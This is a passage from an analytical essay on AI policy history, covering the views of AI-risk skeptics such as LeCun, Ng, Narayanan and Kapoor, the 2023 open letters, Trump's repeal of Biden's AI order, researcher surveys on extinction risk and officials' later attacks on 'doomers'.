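Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, had argued for years that language models don't reason reliably. He and LeCun largely agree on that point, but Marcus, unlike LeCun, sees the weakness of current AI as a reason to regulate it. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. That May, testifying alongside Altman at a Senate hearing, he asked for a federal agency that would review AI systems before their wide release, much as regulators review drugs. Marcus considers extinction unlikely, but he worries that criminals will misuse AI that is powerful and unreliable, and that companies will connect it to important systems before it works properly.

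Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case against basing policy on the risk of catastrophe. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* came out in April 2025, after the repeal. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on how technologies spread. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organisations then rearrange their work around the products. Even if invention is fast, that rearrangement is slow, especially in medicine, finance and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences and safety rules apply. They expect this to leave time to correct problems. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, meaning how much it can change in the world.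 They argue that people can limit its power with audits, monitoring and restrictions on what it can access, even if nobody has found a way to guarantee that its goals are good.

They conclude from this that governments should focus on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They favour transparency, reporting of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose nonproliferation (limiting who may build or download powerful models) because it would concentrate the technology in a few firms and leave everyone exposed if the limits failed.

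Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest in assuming that AI becomes dangerous only as people adopt it. A cautious hospital may take ten years to trust an AI system, but an attacker needs nobody's approval, and a laboratory can use its own models to speed up its research as soon as it has them. They would answer that defenders get the same tools, which is a more plausible answer for software flaws than for pathogens, because programmers can patch a server faster than a country can vaccinate its people.

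Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google forced out in 2020, reject talk of extinction more bluntly than Narayanan and Kapoor. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), they and two co-authors argued that language models string words together without understanding them and reproduce the prejudices in their training data. When the pause letter appeared, the four replied that its fears about powerful digital minds distracted from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking data without permission. They wanted the law to make developers disclose their training data and the design of their models, and tell people when text or images come from a machine. These duties would have applied to organisations building such systems generally, not only to developers of the largest models.

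Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the boom in neural networks, is the mildest of the group. She has said she respects Hinton's concerns but cares more about current risks. In a *Financial Times* article before the Paris summit in February 2025, she asked governments to base AI policy on science, not science fiction, to be pragmatic, and to support academics and open-source developers. She opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024, but then co-led a panel advising the state's governor. In June 2025, after Trump had abolished the federal duty to report, the panel recommended transparency requirements for frontier developers, independent assessments of their models and protection for whistleblowers.

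| Scientist | Employers and business interests | View of catastrophic risk | What they asked governments to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Meta until 2025, then his own company, AMI Labs; New York University | Current systems cannot lead to it | Regulate products; leave research and open-weight models alone |
| Andrew Ng | AI Fund and other AI companies; Amazon's board from 2024 | Hard to see how extinction could happen | Regulate applications; no reporting duty based on computing power |
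| Fei-Fei Li | Stanford; World Labs from 2024 | Present risks come first | Fund academic AI; require transparency from frontier developers |
| Gary Marcus | New York University (emeritus); sold an AI company to Uber in 2016 | Extinction unlikely, serious misuse likely | Create an agency; review systems before release |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Princeton | Speculative, and slow adoption leaves time | Build resilience; require transparency; don't restrict open models |
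| Bender and Gebru | University of Washington; a research institute that charitable foundations fund | A distraction from present harm | Force disclosure of training data; label synthetic media |

A president who wanted to follow these scientists as a group would probably have dropped the computing threshold, kept open-weight models legal, and proposed product rules or disclosure requirements to replace what he had abolished. Trump did the first two but not the third. LeCun and Ng would have objected least to the lack of a replacement, and Marcus, Bender and Gebru most.

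### Two letters in one week

In the autumn of 2023 the skeptics signed two collective statements, which appeared within days of Biden's order and the British summit. Mozilla, the nonprofit group behind the Firefox browser, published the first, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, on 31 October. More than 1,800 people signed it, including LeCun, Ng, Narayanan and Joelle Pineau, who, like LeCun, was a research leader at Meta.

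The signatories conceded that bad actors can abuse open models, but said that proprietary systems carry the same risks and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight corporate control can protect people from society-wide harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. They also wanted regulators to have tools to monitor large AI systems, and described their aim as "a race to AI safety".

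That wording was broad enough to attract people who agreed on little else. Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, known for exposing bias in facial recognition, signed it, and so did Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Alondra Nelson, who later condemned Trump's repeal of Biden's order as politically motivated, also signed. The signatories acknowledged that they held different views, even about how developers should release open models. Signing the Mozilla statement is therefore good evidence that someone valued openness, but almost no evidence that they doubted catastrophic risk or wanted the order repealed.

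Andreessen Horowitz sent the second, narrower letter to Biden and posted it on X on 3 November. The signatories included LeCun, Andreessen, Horowitz and the video-game programmer John Carmack. Stars and Stripes also named Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, who had signed the Mozilla statement as well, Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, and Shopify's head, Tobi Lütke, who had tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that a duty to report to the government would probably make AI harder and more expensive to develop and might hurt open-source developers. A few months later, Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

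Developers usually can't tell from a model's parameters why it gave a particular answer, so people who want safety rules often call such models black boxes. The letter's signatories told Biden that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm used the same sentence in written evidence to the British Parliament.

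The claim was false. A month earlier, researchers at Anthropic had published one of the most promising results in the field, but it concerned a model with a single layer, far simpler than any commercial chatbot. If the claim had been true, it would have removed one of the best reasons for caution, because inspectors could have looked inside a model for a dangerous skill or a hidden aim and relied much less on tests of its behaviour. In June 2024, after the journalist Garrison Lovely drew attention to the passage, Carmack and Casado both admitted that it was wrong. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter.

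A researcher of LeCun's standing would normally spot such an error, and Carmack's explanation suggests that some signatories signed a text they had not checked. This resembles the pattern Oreskes and Conway describe, in which an interested party uses a scientist's reputation. An investment firm organised the letter, and a Turing Award winner's signature made its technical claims look sounder than they were. Yet there is little sign that the false claim shaped later policy. Biden kept his order, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for breakthroughs in interpretability, which would make no sense if the problem were already solved.

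The scientists' request about open models fared better, and this happened before Trump took office. Biden's order had told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency reported that the evidence did not justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. LeCun and Ng had feared that talk of extinction would lead Washington to ban or restrict open models, but no federal rule had done so when Trump repealed Biden's order.

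### Employers, investors and sincerity

LeCun worked for Meta when he signed both letters. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, and a rule against open weights would have ended that strategy. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop an alternative to language models, so he now has a commercial reason to say that language models are a dead end. Ng's AI Fund creates and invests in startups, which he said the reporting rule would eventually burden. Li published her criticism of the California bill in the summer of 2024. That year her company World Labs, which builds AI that models three-dimensional space, raised its first money from investors that included Andreessen Horowitz.

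Scientists can sincerely hold views that also serve their interests. People often choose employers who share their opinions, and in some cases the opinion clearly came first. Ng compared killer robots to overpopulation on Mars before he started AI Fund. LeCun co-wrote an article called "Don't Fear the Terminator" in 2019, more than three years before Meta released Llama. At Meta he pushed for open release as well as defending it. French Tech Journal reports that company leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2 openly, with LeCun arguing vehemently in favour, until Mark Zuckerberg agreed. LeCun held the same opinions after he left Meta.

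Financial interests also predict the scientists' opinions less well than one might expect. Ng sits on the board of Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, one of the companies LeCun accuses of lobbying against open source. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bender work at universities and also doubt the extinction scenario. Hassabis and Amodei warned of extinction while running laboratories that stood to lose from strict rules, or to gain from rules that shut out rivals. Disqualifying everyone with a financial interest would exclude people on both sides.

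Companies' interests still affect which scientists' views reach officials, because a company can choose which scientists to quote and doesn't need to change their minds. Andreessen Horowitz agreed with LeCun on open models and asked for his signature. It had no reason to seek Bender's, since she also thinks extinction talk is nonsense but would have asked the firm's startups to publish their training data. The result was a selective picture of scientific dissent, even if every scientist in it was honest.

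### How many researchers agree with the skeptics

In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. So at least half of them put the chance at 5% or less, and a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

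These numbers give some support to both camps. Most researchers think catastrophe is unlikely, as the skeptics say, but a 5% chance of the end of humanity is enormous, and no regulator would license a reactor with such odds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes LeCun's estimate as effectively zero, which is far from the typical answer. A politician who relied on him alone would have heard a distinguished researcher's minority opinion.

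His technical opinion is more widely shared. In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76% said that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AI with general human abilities. Many researchers therefore seem to accept LeCun's premise about language models without sharing his confidence that the future is safe, perhaps because they expect someone to find a better method. Even LeCun appears to disagree mainly about timing. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* lists him as the most skeptical of the leading figures it compares, but his forecast for human-level AI is still between 2040 and 2050 or later, which is within the lifetime of most people now at school.

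*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Skeptics may not have encountered the arguments, but the same pattern could appear even if the arguments were bad, because people who find a fear silly have less reason to read about it than people who are already frightened. LeCun, who has argued with Hinton and Bengio in public for years, certainly knows the arguments.

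Only about 15% of the people Grace's team contacted completed the survey, and researchers who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Such self-selection effects can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median member of a self-selected audience at Harvard, asked nearly the same question before the event, put the risk between 40% and 60%. Wording and the two-year gap between the surveys may explain some of the difference from Grace's results. The researchers' answers also date from 2023, before most of the progress that followed ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of what Trump's advisers could have learned before the repeal than of what researchers think in 2026.

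### What they said about Trump's decisions

Ng welcomed the shift most warmly. After Vance's speech in Paris, he wrote in his newsletter that he was thrilled to see the government focus on AI's opportunities. He preferred the term "responsible AI" to "AI safety" because he thinks safety depends on how people use a technology. In July 2025 he said he was disappointed that Congress had dropped the ban on state AI laws, arguing that lobbyists find it easiest to win anti-competitive rules while a technology is new and poorly understood. He praised the Action Plan's support for open models but criticized the administration's restrictions on skilled immigration, which he considered a gift to America's competitors.

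LeCun opposed Trump in the 2024 election, and his best-known complaint about the new administration was that it seemed set on destroying public funding for research. But he agreed with its officials about regulatory capture. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model to automate much of a spying campaign, and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy called urgently for regulation. LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". The vice president had already made that argument in Paris, so LeCun's views are hard to explain by partisanship.

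Other skeptics opposed the policy itself. Ng wanted a ban on state laws, but Marcus opposed it. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, had signed the Mozilla statement with LeCun and Ng. In July 2025 her institute responded to the Action Plan with a rival "People's AI Action Plan". Dozens of organisations supported the rival plan and accused the White House of letting big technology companies write the rules.

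The investors who had organised the letter to Biden were pleased. In the August 2025 a16z podcast *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) celebrated a move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" and praised the Action Plan for putting scientific progress and open source at its centre. When they summarised what had changed the narrative, they mentioned China's rapid progress but not LeCun, Ng or any other scientist.

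## When Trump and his party committed to repeal

On 2 December 2023, 33 days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel it once he was back in office. He gave censorship as the reason, rather than claiming that AI was harmless, and two months later he said AI might be the most dangerous thing there is. His party put the promise to repeal the order into its platform in July 2024.

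| Date | Event | Reason or worry voiced at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Risks to security, rights and workers |
| 31 October and 3 November 2023 | Mozilla publishes its joint statement; Andreessen Horowitz posts its letter to Biden | Openness, concentration of power, burdens on small developers |
| 28 November 2023 | Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas discusses AI at a conference | Hackers, smuggling, disinformation |
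| 2 December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel the order | Censorship |
| 2 February 2024 | Fox Business publishes an interview in which Trump calls AI dangerous | Faked video |
| June 2024 | Trump courts technology investors and calls AI "alarming" on a podcast | Faked video, losing the lead to China |
| 8 July 2024 | A Republican committee approves a platform that promises repeal | Innovation, "Radical Leftwing ideas" |
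| Mid-July 2024 | Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz endorse Trump; the party convention adopts the platform | Andreessen cites regulation and China |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the election | |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | In the text, only DEI and other complaints unrelated to AI |

### The promise in Cedar Rapids

Six weeks before Iowa's Republicans cast the first votes of the 2024 primaries, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids that he would cancel Biden's AI order and, on "day one", outlaw the use of AI to censor Americans. He had been telling the crowd that Democrats wanted to control their speech, social media, cars and dishwashers. He presented the AI promise as a response to censorship, saying that Biden's Homeland Security secretary had admitted that week to "weaponizing artificial intelligence to target American citizens for political speech". AI took up roughly one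 minute of the speech, which lasted about 77 minutes, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Holds a Campaign Rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa* (2023). The local newspaper's long report, *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids* (Barton, 2023), did not mention the AI promise.

Trump was probably referring to an interview Mayorkas had given four days earlier at a conference run by the news site Axios. Mayorkas said customs officers were using AI to spot unusual traffic patterns among vehicles that might be carrying fentanyl, and investigators were using it to picture how a missing child would look years later, according to Axios' *Mayorkas* (2023). He also spoke about hackers and about teaching the public "digital literacy". Defense One's *DHS aims to lead in fight against ‘adversarial’ AI* (2023) reports that he wanted to reduce the risk of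 people using AI to spread disinformation or develop biological weapons. MeriTalk's Rascon reports that he also described a truck the software picked out in 1.4 seconds, which was carrying about 75 kilograms of narcotics.

None of these accounts contains an admission that the department was using AI against anyone's political speech. The closest they come is mentioning disinformation, which many Republicans had come to see as an official word for opinions Democrats disliked. *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden’s executive order*, published by the conservative site The Post Millennial, includes the accusation alongside remarks by Mayorkas on Biden's order, which don't support it either.

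Trump's audience had reasons to find the accusation plausible. In 2022 Mayorkas's department announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Conservatives called it Orwellian, as Crime and Justice News' *Mayorkas Says DHS Information Board Is Not 'Orwellian'* recounts, and the department dropped it within months. In September 2023 the department promised to use AI only in ways the Constitution allows. *Mayorkas Issues ‘Pinky Promise’ to Not Weaponize AI Against Americans* (2023), from the conservative media group NewsBusters, argued that the department's earlier censorship efforts with technology companies made this hard to believe. Biden signed his order six weeks later, so the grievance behind the Iowa promise was older than both the order and the letters that the skeptical scientists signed that autumn.

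The order had very little to do with Trump's grievance. According to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024), it pushed for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content but otherwise did not deal with how social media companies moderate posts. Cancelling it would not have stopped the conduct he described. He seems to have chosen it because it was a Biden order with "artificial intelligence" in its name, and it was a month old and in the news. On 20 January 2025, the day he revoked it, he also signed a separate order against federal censorship of Americans' speech.

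### The platform and the people who wrote it

The Republican Party (2024) gave AI two sentences in its platform, under the heading "Champion Innovation", between sections on cryptocurrency and space. Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump had already raised free speech in Iowa, but the complaint about innovation was new.

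The party did not explain which ideas it had in mind. The National Committee gave reporters no further reasons, and the Trump campaign did not reply. The likeliest target is the half of the order that dealt with civil rights, which by then had led to guidance on the government's use of AI in decisions about benefits and a rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes. Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon is harder to describe as left-wing. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in Biden's White House, told TIME that every American should be concerned if the campaign thought the order's national security safeguards were "radical liberal ideas". The party's drafters may not have separated the two halves, since a promise to repeal the order covered both.

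Nobody signed the platform, and reports differ on who wrote it. The Republican National Committee's *RNC, Trump Campaign Announce Leadership for 2024 Republican National Convention's Platform Committee* (2024) named a former ambassador, Randy Evans, to run the committee, with Trump's former budget director Russ Vought and the activist Ed Martin in charge of policy. But WBUR (2024), citing the Washington Post, reported that a small Trump team under the speechwriter Vince Haley wrote the text and Trump edited it. Swan, Goldmacher and Haberman (2024) reported in *How Trump Dominated His Own Party on a New G.O.P. Platform* that Trump dictated parts of it. His staff locked up the delegates' phones before showing them the text, and the committee endorsed it within hours. WORLD's *How the GOP cut 50 pages from its platform in a day* reported that organisers also skipped the usual subcommittees and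 that delegates did not know who had written it.

Haley and a colleague, Ross Worthington, also wrote the first drafts of Trump's policy videos, according to Axios' *Trump's new policy wonks are proteges of Stephen Miller and Newt Gingrich* (2024). The political scientist Marjorie Hershey told The Christian Science Monitor, in *New GOP platform reflects Trump's dramatic reshaping of the party* (2024), that the platform was essentially "a series of outtakes from Trump's rally speeches". The AI passage fits that description well, because it repeats a rally promise made seven months earlier. None of the people reporters connect with the drafting is an AI researcher.

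The words about innovation may have come from elsewhere. The industry group TechNet and several think tanks had complained since the autumn that the order would stifle innovation. By July Trump had also spent time with technology investors. According to Fortune, Horowitz said that he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner, and on their podcast he read the AI passage aloud and said it sounded "like a good plan to me". Fortune gives no date for the dinner, so it could have been before or after the drafting. If investors did influence the platform, they probably supplied a second reason for a promise Trump had already made.

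Trump kept both reasons once in office. Executive Order 14179 reads much like a longer version of the platform's two sentences. It repeats the phrase "human flourishing" and adds the goal of dominance.

While the party was adopting the platform, allies of Trump were drafting an order to replace Biden's. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described a draft with a section called "Make America First in AI". The drafters wanted a series of large military AI projects, an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. An anonymous source said that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had taken part. The institute said the draft was not its official position, and the campaign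 said that only announcements from Trump or his authorised staff counted. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was working on its own AI policies for Project 2025, a plan for a second Trump term that the campaign had disowned.

These drafts are weak evidence of what Trump wanted, but they show what people close to him had in mind. The drafts would have kept some testing of models and handed it to industry. Trump's January orders included one of the draft's main ideas, the review of regulations, but not the industry-led agencies.

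### What Trump said about AI himself

Two months after Cedar Rapids, Trump brought up AI himself when the Fox Business host Maria Bartiromo interviewed him about digital currencies. He called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" and "so scary", because "there's no real solution", The Washington Times (2024) reported. He wanted something "done fast". As an example, he described a faked video of himself promoting a product he had never endorsed. He complained that even experts could not tell the difference, and he called this a tremendous security problem. Voters in New Hampshire had recently received automated calls that imitated Biden's voice and told them not to vote.

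Trump returned to the subject in June 2024 on a podcast with the YouTuber Logan Paul. According to TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* (2024), he called AI a "superpower" that wrote beautifully but had "alarming" capabilities. He imagined a faked video of an American president announcing that nuclear missiles are on their way, and a rival leader firing back before learning that it is false. He said he had asked Elon Musk whether that leader could tell, and Musk had said no. Trump also said the country had to "take the lead over China" and that environmentalists' objections to AI's energy use could hold it back.

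A nuclear war started by a faked video would be a catastrophe, but people would start it, because a machine had helped to deceive them. In these interviews Trump was thinking mostly about faked video and voice, and he showed no sign of worrying, as Hinton and Bengio did, that a system could escape its makers' control. His answers also sound improvised, so they are probably a better guide to his own opinions than a platform.

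Trump was therefore promising to repeal a safety order while telling interviewers that AI frightened him. He didn't give disbelief in AI's dangers as his reason for repeal, and it can't have been his whole opinion. Repeal would even cancel Biden's push for watermarks, which was meant to help people recognise faked material, the harm Trump feared most. Either he didn't know that the order included this policy or he cared more about getting rid of the rest.

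The interviews don't show that Trump disagreed with the skeptical scientists. They dispute loss of control and extinction, but hardly any of them denies that criminals can fake a video. A politician who wants quick action against faked endorsements and an end to a reporting duty for model developers is close to Ng's view that governments should regulate uses and not models, whether or not he has heard of Ng. The interviews are evidence against the idea that a scientist had persuaded Trump that AI was safe, but much weaker evidence on whether anyone had persuaded him or his staff that extinction was a fantasy.

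### The dates and the four explanations

Scientific dissent was public before Trump committed to repeal, so it passes the hoop test on timing. In October, LeCun had accused the big laboratories of seeking regulatory capture, and Andreessen Horowitz posted its letter, with LeCun's signature, 29 days before the Iowa promise. Anyone on Trump's staff could have read either. Passing this test shows only that the scientists could have influenced the commitment, and so far no evidence has emerged that Trump or his speechwriters had encountered the argument by then.

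The reason Trump gave is stronger evidence than the date. It came from a quarrel over Homeland Security and political speech that had been going on since 2022, in which the skeptical scientists played no part. In the passage on AI he did not mention small developers, open models or exaggerated fears, the subjects of the letters. A speechwriter might have known these points and left them out, since a rally crowd would care more about censorship than about model weights. But the censorship complaint is enough to explain the promise, and Trump could have made it even if LeCun and Ng had never written about extinction.

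Lobbying explains later events better than it explains the timing of the promise. Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, more than seven months after he made the promise in Cedar Rapids, so their endorsements can't have prompted it. The promise may have helped to attract the endorsements. In December 2023 Horowitz attacked efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" (FLOPs are computing operations) and said that his firm would support "like-minded candidates", according to TIME. Trump had by then taken the position Horowitz wanted, for a different reason. Musk doesn't fit well into any account in which investors rejected warnings of catastrophe, because he had signed the pause letter of March 2023.

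Industry may still have approached Trump or his party earlier, because companies began complaining about the order as soon as Biden signed it. The same platform also included a change of mind that suited an industry. Trump called Bitcoin a scam in 2021, and in 2024 his party promised to defend people's right to mine it. But industry had no need to change his mind about the AI order.

Competition with China is the weakest explanation for the original promise to repeal the order. Trump didn't bring up China when he made the promise, and the platform's sentences on AI don't mention it either. He did connect AI with China on Paul's podcast in June 2024. No Chinese breakthrough prompted the revocation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that later alarmed American investors and officials, on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order. Competition with China may still have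 made it easier for his advisers to stand by the promise, and it became one of their main arguments afterwards.

Partisan politics fits the sequence of events best. Trump made the promise at a campaign rally, before most agencies had carried out the order, and he blamed Biden and the "radical left". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nextgov that Biden had "quickly politicized this issue" by acting without Congress, and he called the promise in the Republican platform an unsurprising response. Thierer favours light regulation, but Republicans could resent a 110-page order from a Democratic president without sharing his views on AI.

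Republican voters were not demanding repeal. In an autumn 2023 Ipsos poll, over 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's measures, including standards and tests for AI safety. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution about advanced AI, found that 75% of each party's voters preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be first. The institute had an interest in that answer, so its figure should be discounted somewhat, but the Ipsos poll also showed support for caution in both parties. The partisan motive for repeal therefore came from Trump and the people around him.

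Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who signed the Mozilla statement, opposed repealing the order. She told TIME that it was one of the decade's biggest achievements in AI policy and that scrapping it would "feel like going back to ground zero". A campaign that had consulted the signatories broadly would also have heard her objection.

Trump's early promise is better evidence about the revocation than about what followed. Neither his Iowa speech nor the platform mentioned AISI, which the Commerce Department had only just announced when he spoke. Eighteen months passed between the rally and the institute's renaming, enough time for officials to hear from investors, security advisers and scientists whom Trump had not met in 2023. Officials' mockery of "doomers" also has no counterpart in his remarks about censorship or faked missile launches. Fortune (2025) traced the agenda of the AI Action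 Plan to ideas that took shape on the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires, several of whom began supporting Trump after he had promised repeal.

Even for the revocation, the promise explains only how it began. Presidents abandon many promises they make at rallies, and Trump had nearly fourteen months to abandon this one. If no other eminent researchers had disputed Hinton's warnings, some adviser might have urged him to keep the reporting duty and drop the rest. The skeptics could have made that advice less likely even if they had no influence on the speech in Cedar Rapids.

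## Whether officials' attacks on "doomers" repeat the scientists' arguments

When Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI order, he didn't mention "doomers". His officials began using the word in 2025, after he had repealed the order. Skeptical scientists had already made some version of most of the arguments the officials made alongside it, but the officials hardly mentioned them. When they credited anyone, it was usually an investor or a writer. The only AI researcher they cited was Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and only on how far off human-level AI is.

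### What the officials said

Most of the mockery came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In June 2025 he told an Amazon conference in Washington that he didn't expect AI to cause a wave of unemployment, as Struyk reported in *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*. Sacks used "doomer" for people who feared job losses as well as those who feared extinction.

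On 9 August, two days after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) has the full text. The same month Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, wrote on X that the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been "a distraction and harmful" and was "now effectively proven wrong". AGI roughly means AI that can do whatever a human expert can.

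On 14 October Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. In early November he repeated the charge on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast, and about a week later he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by rich donors.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke more mildly. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes his complaint about a "general atmosphere of fear" alongside remarks by Sacks and Vance. But he made that complaint in New Delhi in February 2026, about international bodies such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. His nearest phrase from 2025 is in an April speech in Austin, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (2025), where he said the Biden administration's technology policy had been "led by a spirit of fear rather than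 promise". The speech was mainly about stagnation, with examples such as cancelled nuclear plants and the retired Concorde, and AI was a small part of it.

Between them, the officials made five claims: leading companies use safety to shut out competitors, no AI system is pulling far ahead of the others, AGI is not near, open-weight models deserve encouragement, and donors manufactured the public's fear. These claims have different histories, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

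### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971, long before the AI dispute, that firms end up with the regulation they want. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, illustrated the idea with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons and made them respectable, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut.

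Marc Andreessen applied the image to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* and again on a podcast the next month, as Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*. In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI and the bootleggers were companies that wanted "a government-protected cartel". He said these companies wanted protection from both startups and open-source developers. His firm declined to say which companies he meant.

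The best-known statements by skeptical scientists came a few months after Andreessen's. In October 2023, LeCun accused the heads of three laboratories of attempted regulatory capture. Around the same time, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Andreessen may not have been the first to make the argument, though. Altman had asked Congress for regulation in May 2023, and anyone who had read Stigler could have raised the objection then.

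LeCun's post is still the closest match to what Sacks wrote. LeCun complained of both regulatory capture and "fear-mongering campaigns". Two years later Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks may have remembered LeCun's post, but fear-mongering is a common accusation, and by then investors had been talking about regulatory capture for more than two years.

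Sacks also chose a different target from LeCun, who accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei together. Sacks singled out Amodei's company, which he held "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". In August he had praised OpenAI, Altman's company, for releasing an open model. This difference suggests that he was not simply repeating LeCun's argument.

Sacks was responding to Clark's essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. As evidence, Sacks said on the podcast that Clark had compared people who fear AI to a child who thinks there are monsters in the dark, turns on the light and finds them there, according to the machine transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026). Sacks said Clark was "basically admitting the fear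 is made up", although the monsters are real in Sacks's own retelling.

Sacks's other evidence was second-hand. He said a lawyer in the audience had heard Clark admit that transparency laws such as California's SB 53 were a stepping stone to a system in which Washington approves models before release. Even if Clark did say so, wanting that system would not show that he doubted the danger, since a person who sincerely expected a catastrophe would want it too.

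The skeptical scientists' records give Sacks little support here. Marcus, who had no frontier laboratory to protect, had asked the Senate for much the same approval system that Sacks feared, and SB 53 followed the report of the panel that Li co-led.

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". One of the podcast's hosts had asked why Anthropic was buying chips faster than anybody if it believed in the monster. Albergotti reported a similar complaint from the opposite side by Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but calls the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway. Clark and Amodei both rejected the attack on Anthropic. Clark called it "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with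 the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei aligned himself with Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The charge could be true even if Clark isn't lying. Yandle argued that sincere people and self-interested people can want the same law. Andreessen's version still included sincere people, while Sacks's allowed much less for the possibility of sincerity.

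### No runaway system

In his August post Sacks argued against the idea of a rapid take-off, in which one company's AI becomes good enough to improve itself, pulls further ahead with each improvement and soon becomes a "godlike superintelligence". He pointed out that the leading models were clustering around similar scores and that companies kept overtaking one another, which should not happen if one had taken off. He also said that models were specialising, for example in coding or mathematics. He added that they were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", so people had to prompt them and check their work.

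This is decent evidence that no take-off had happened by August 2025, but weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. Five companies with similar systems that none of them can control would be no safer than one, and competition gives each of them a reason to hurry. Sacks didn't discuss this kind of loss of control, or the use of AI to make biological weapons. He conceded that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

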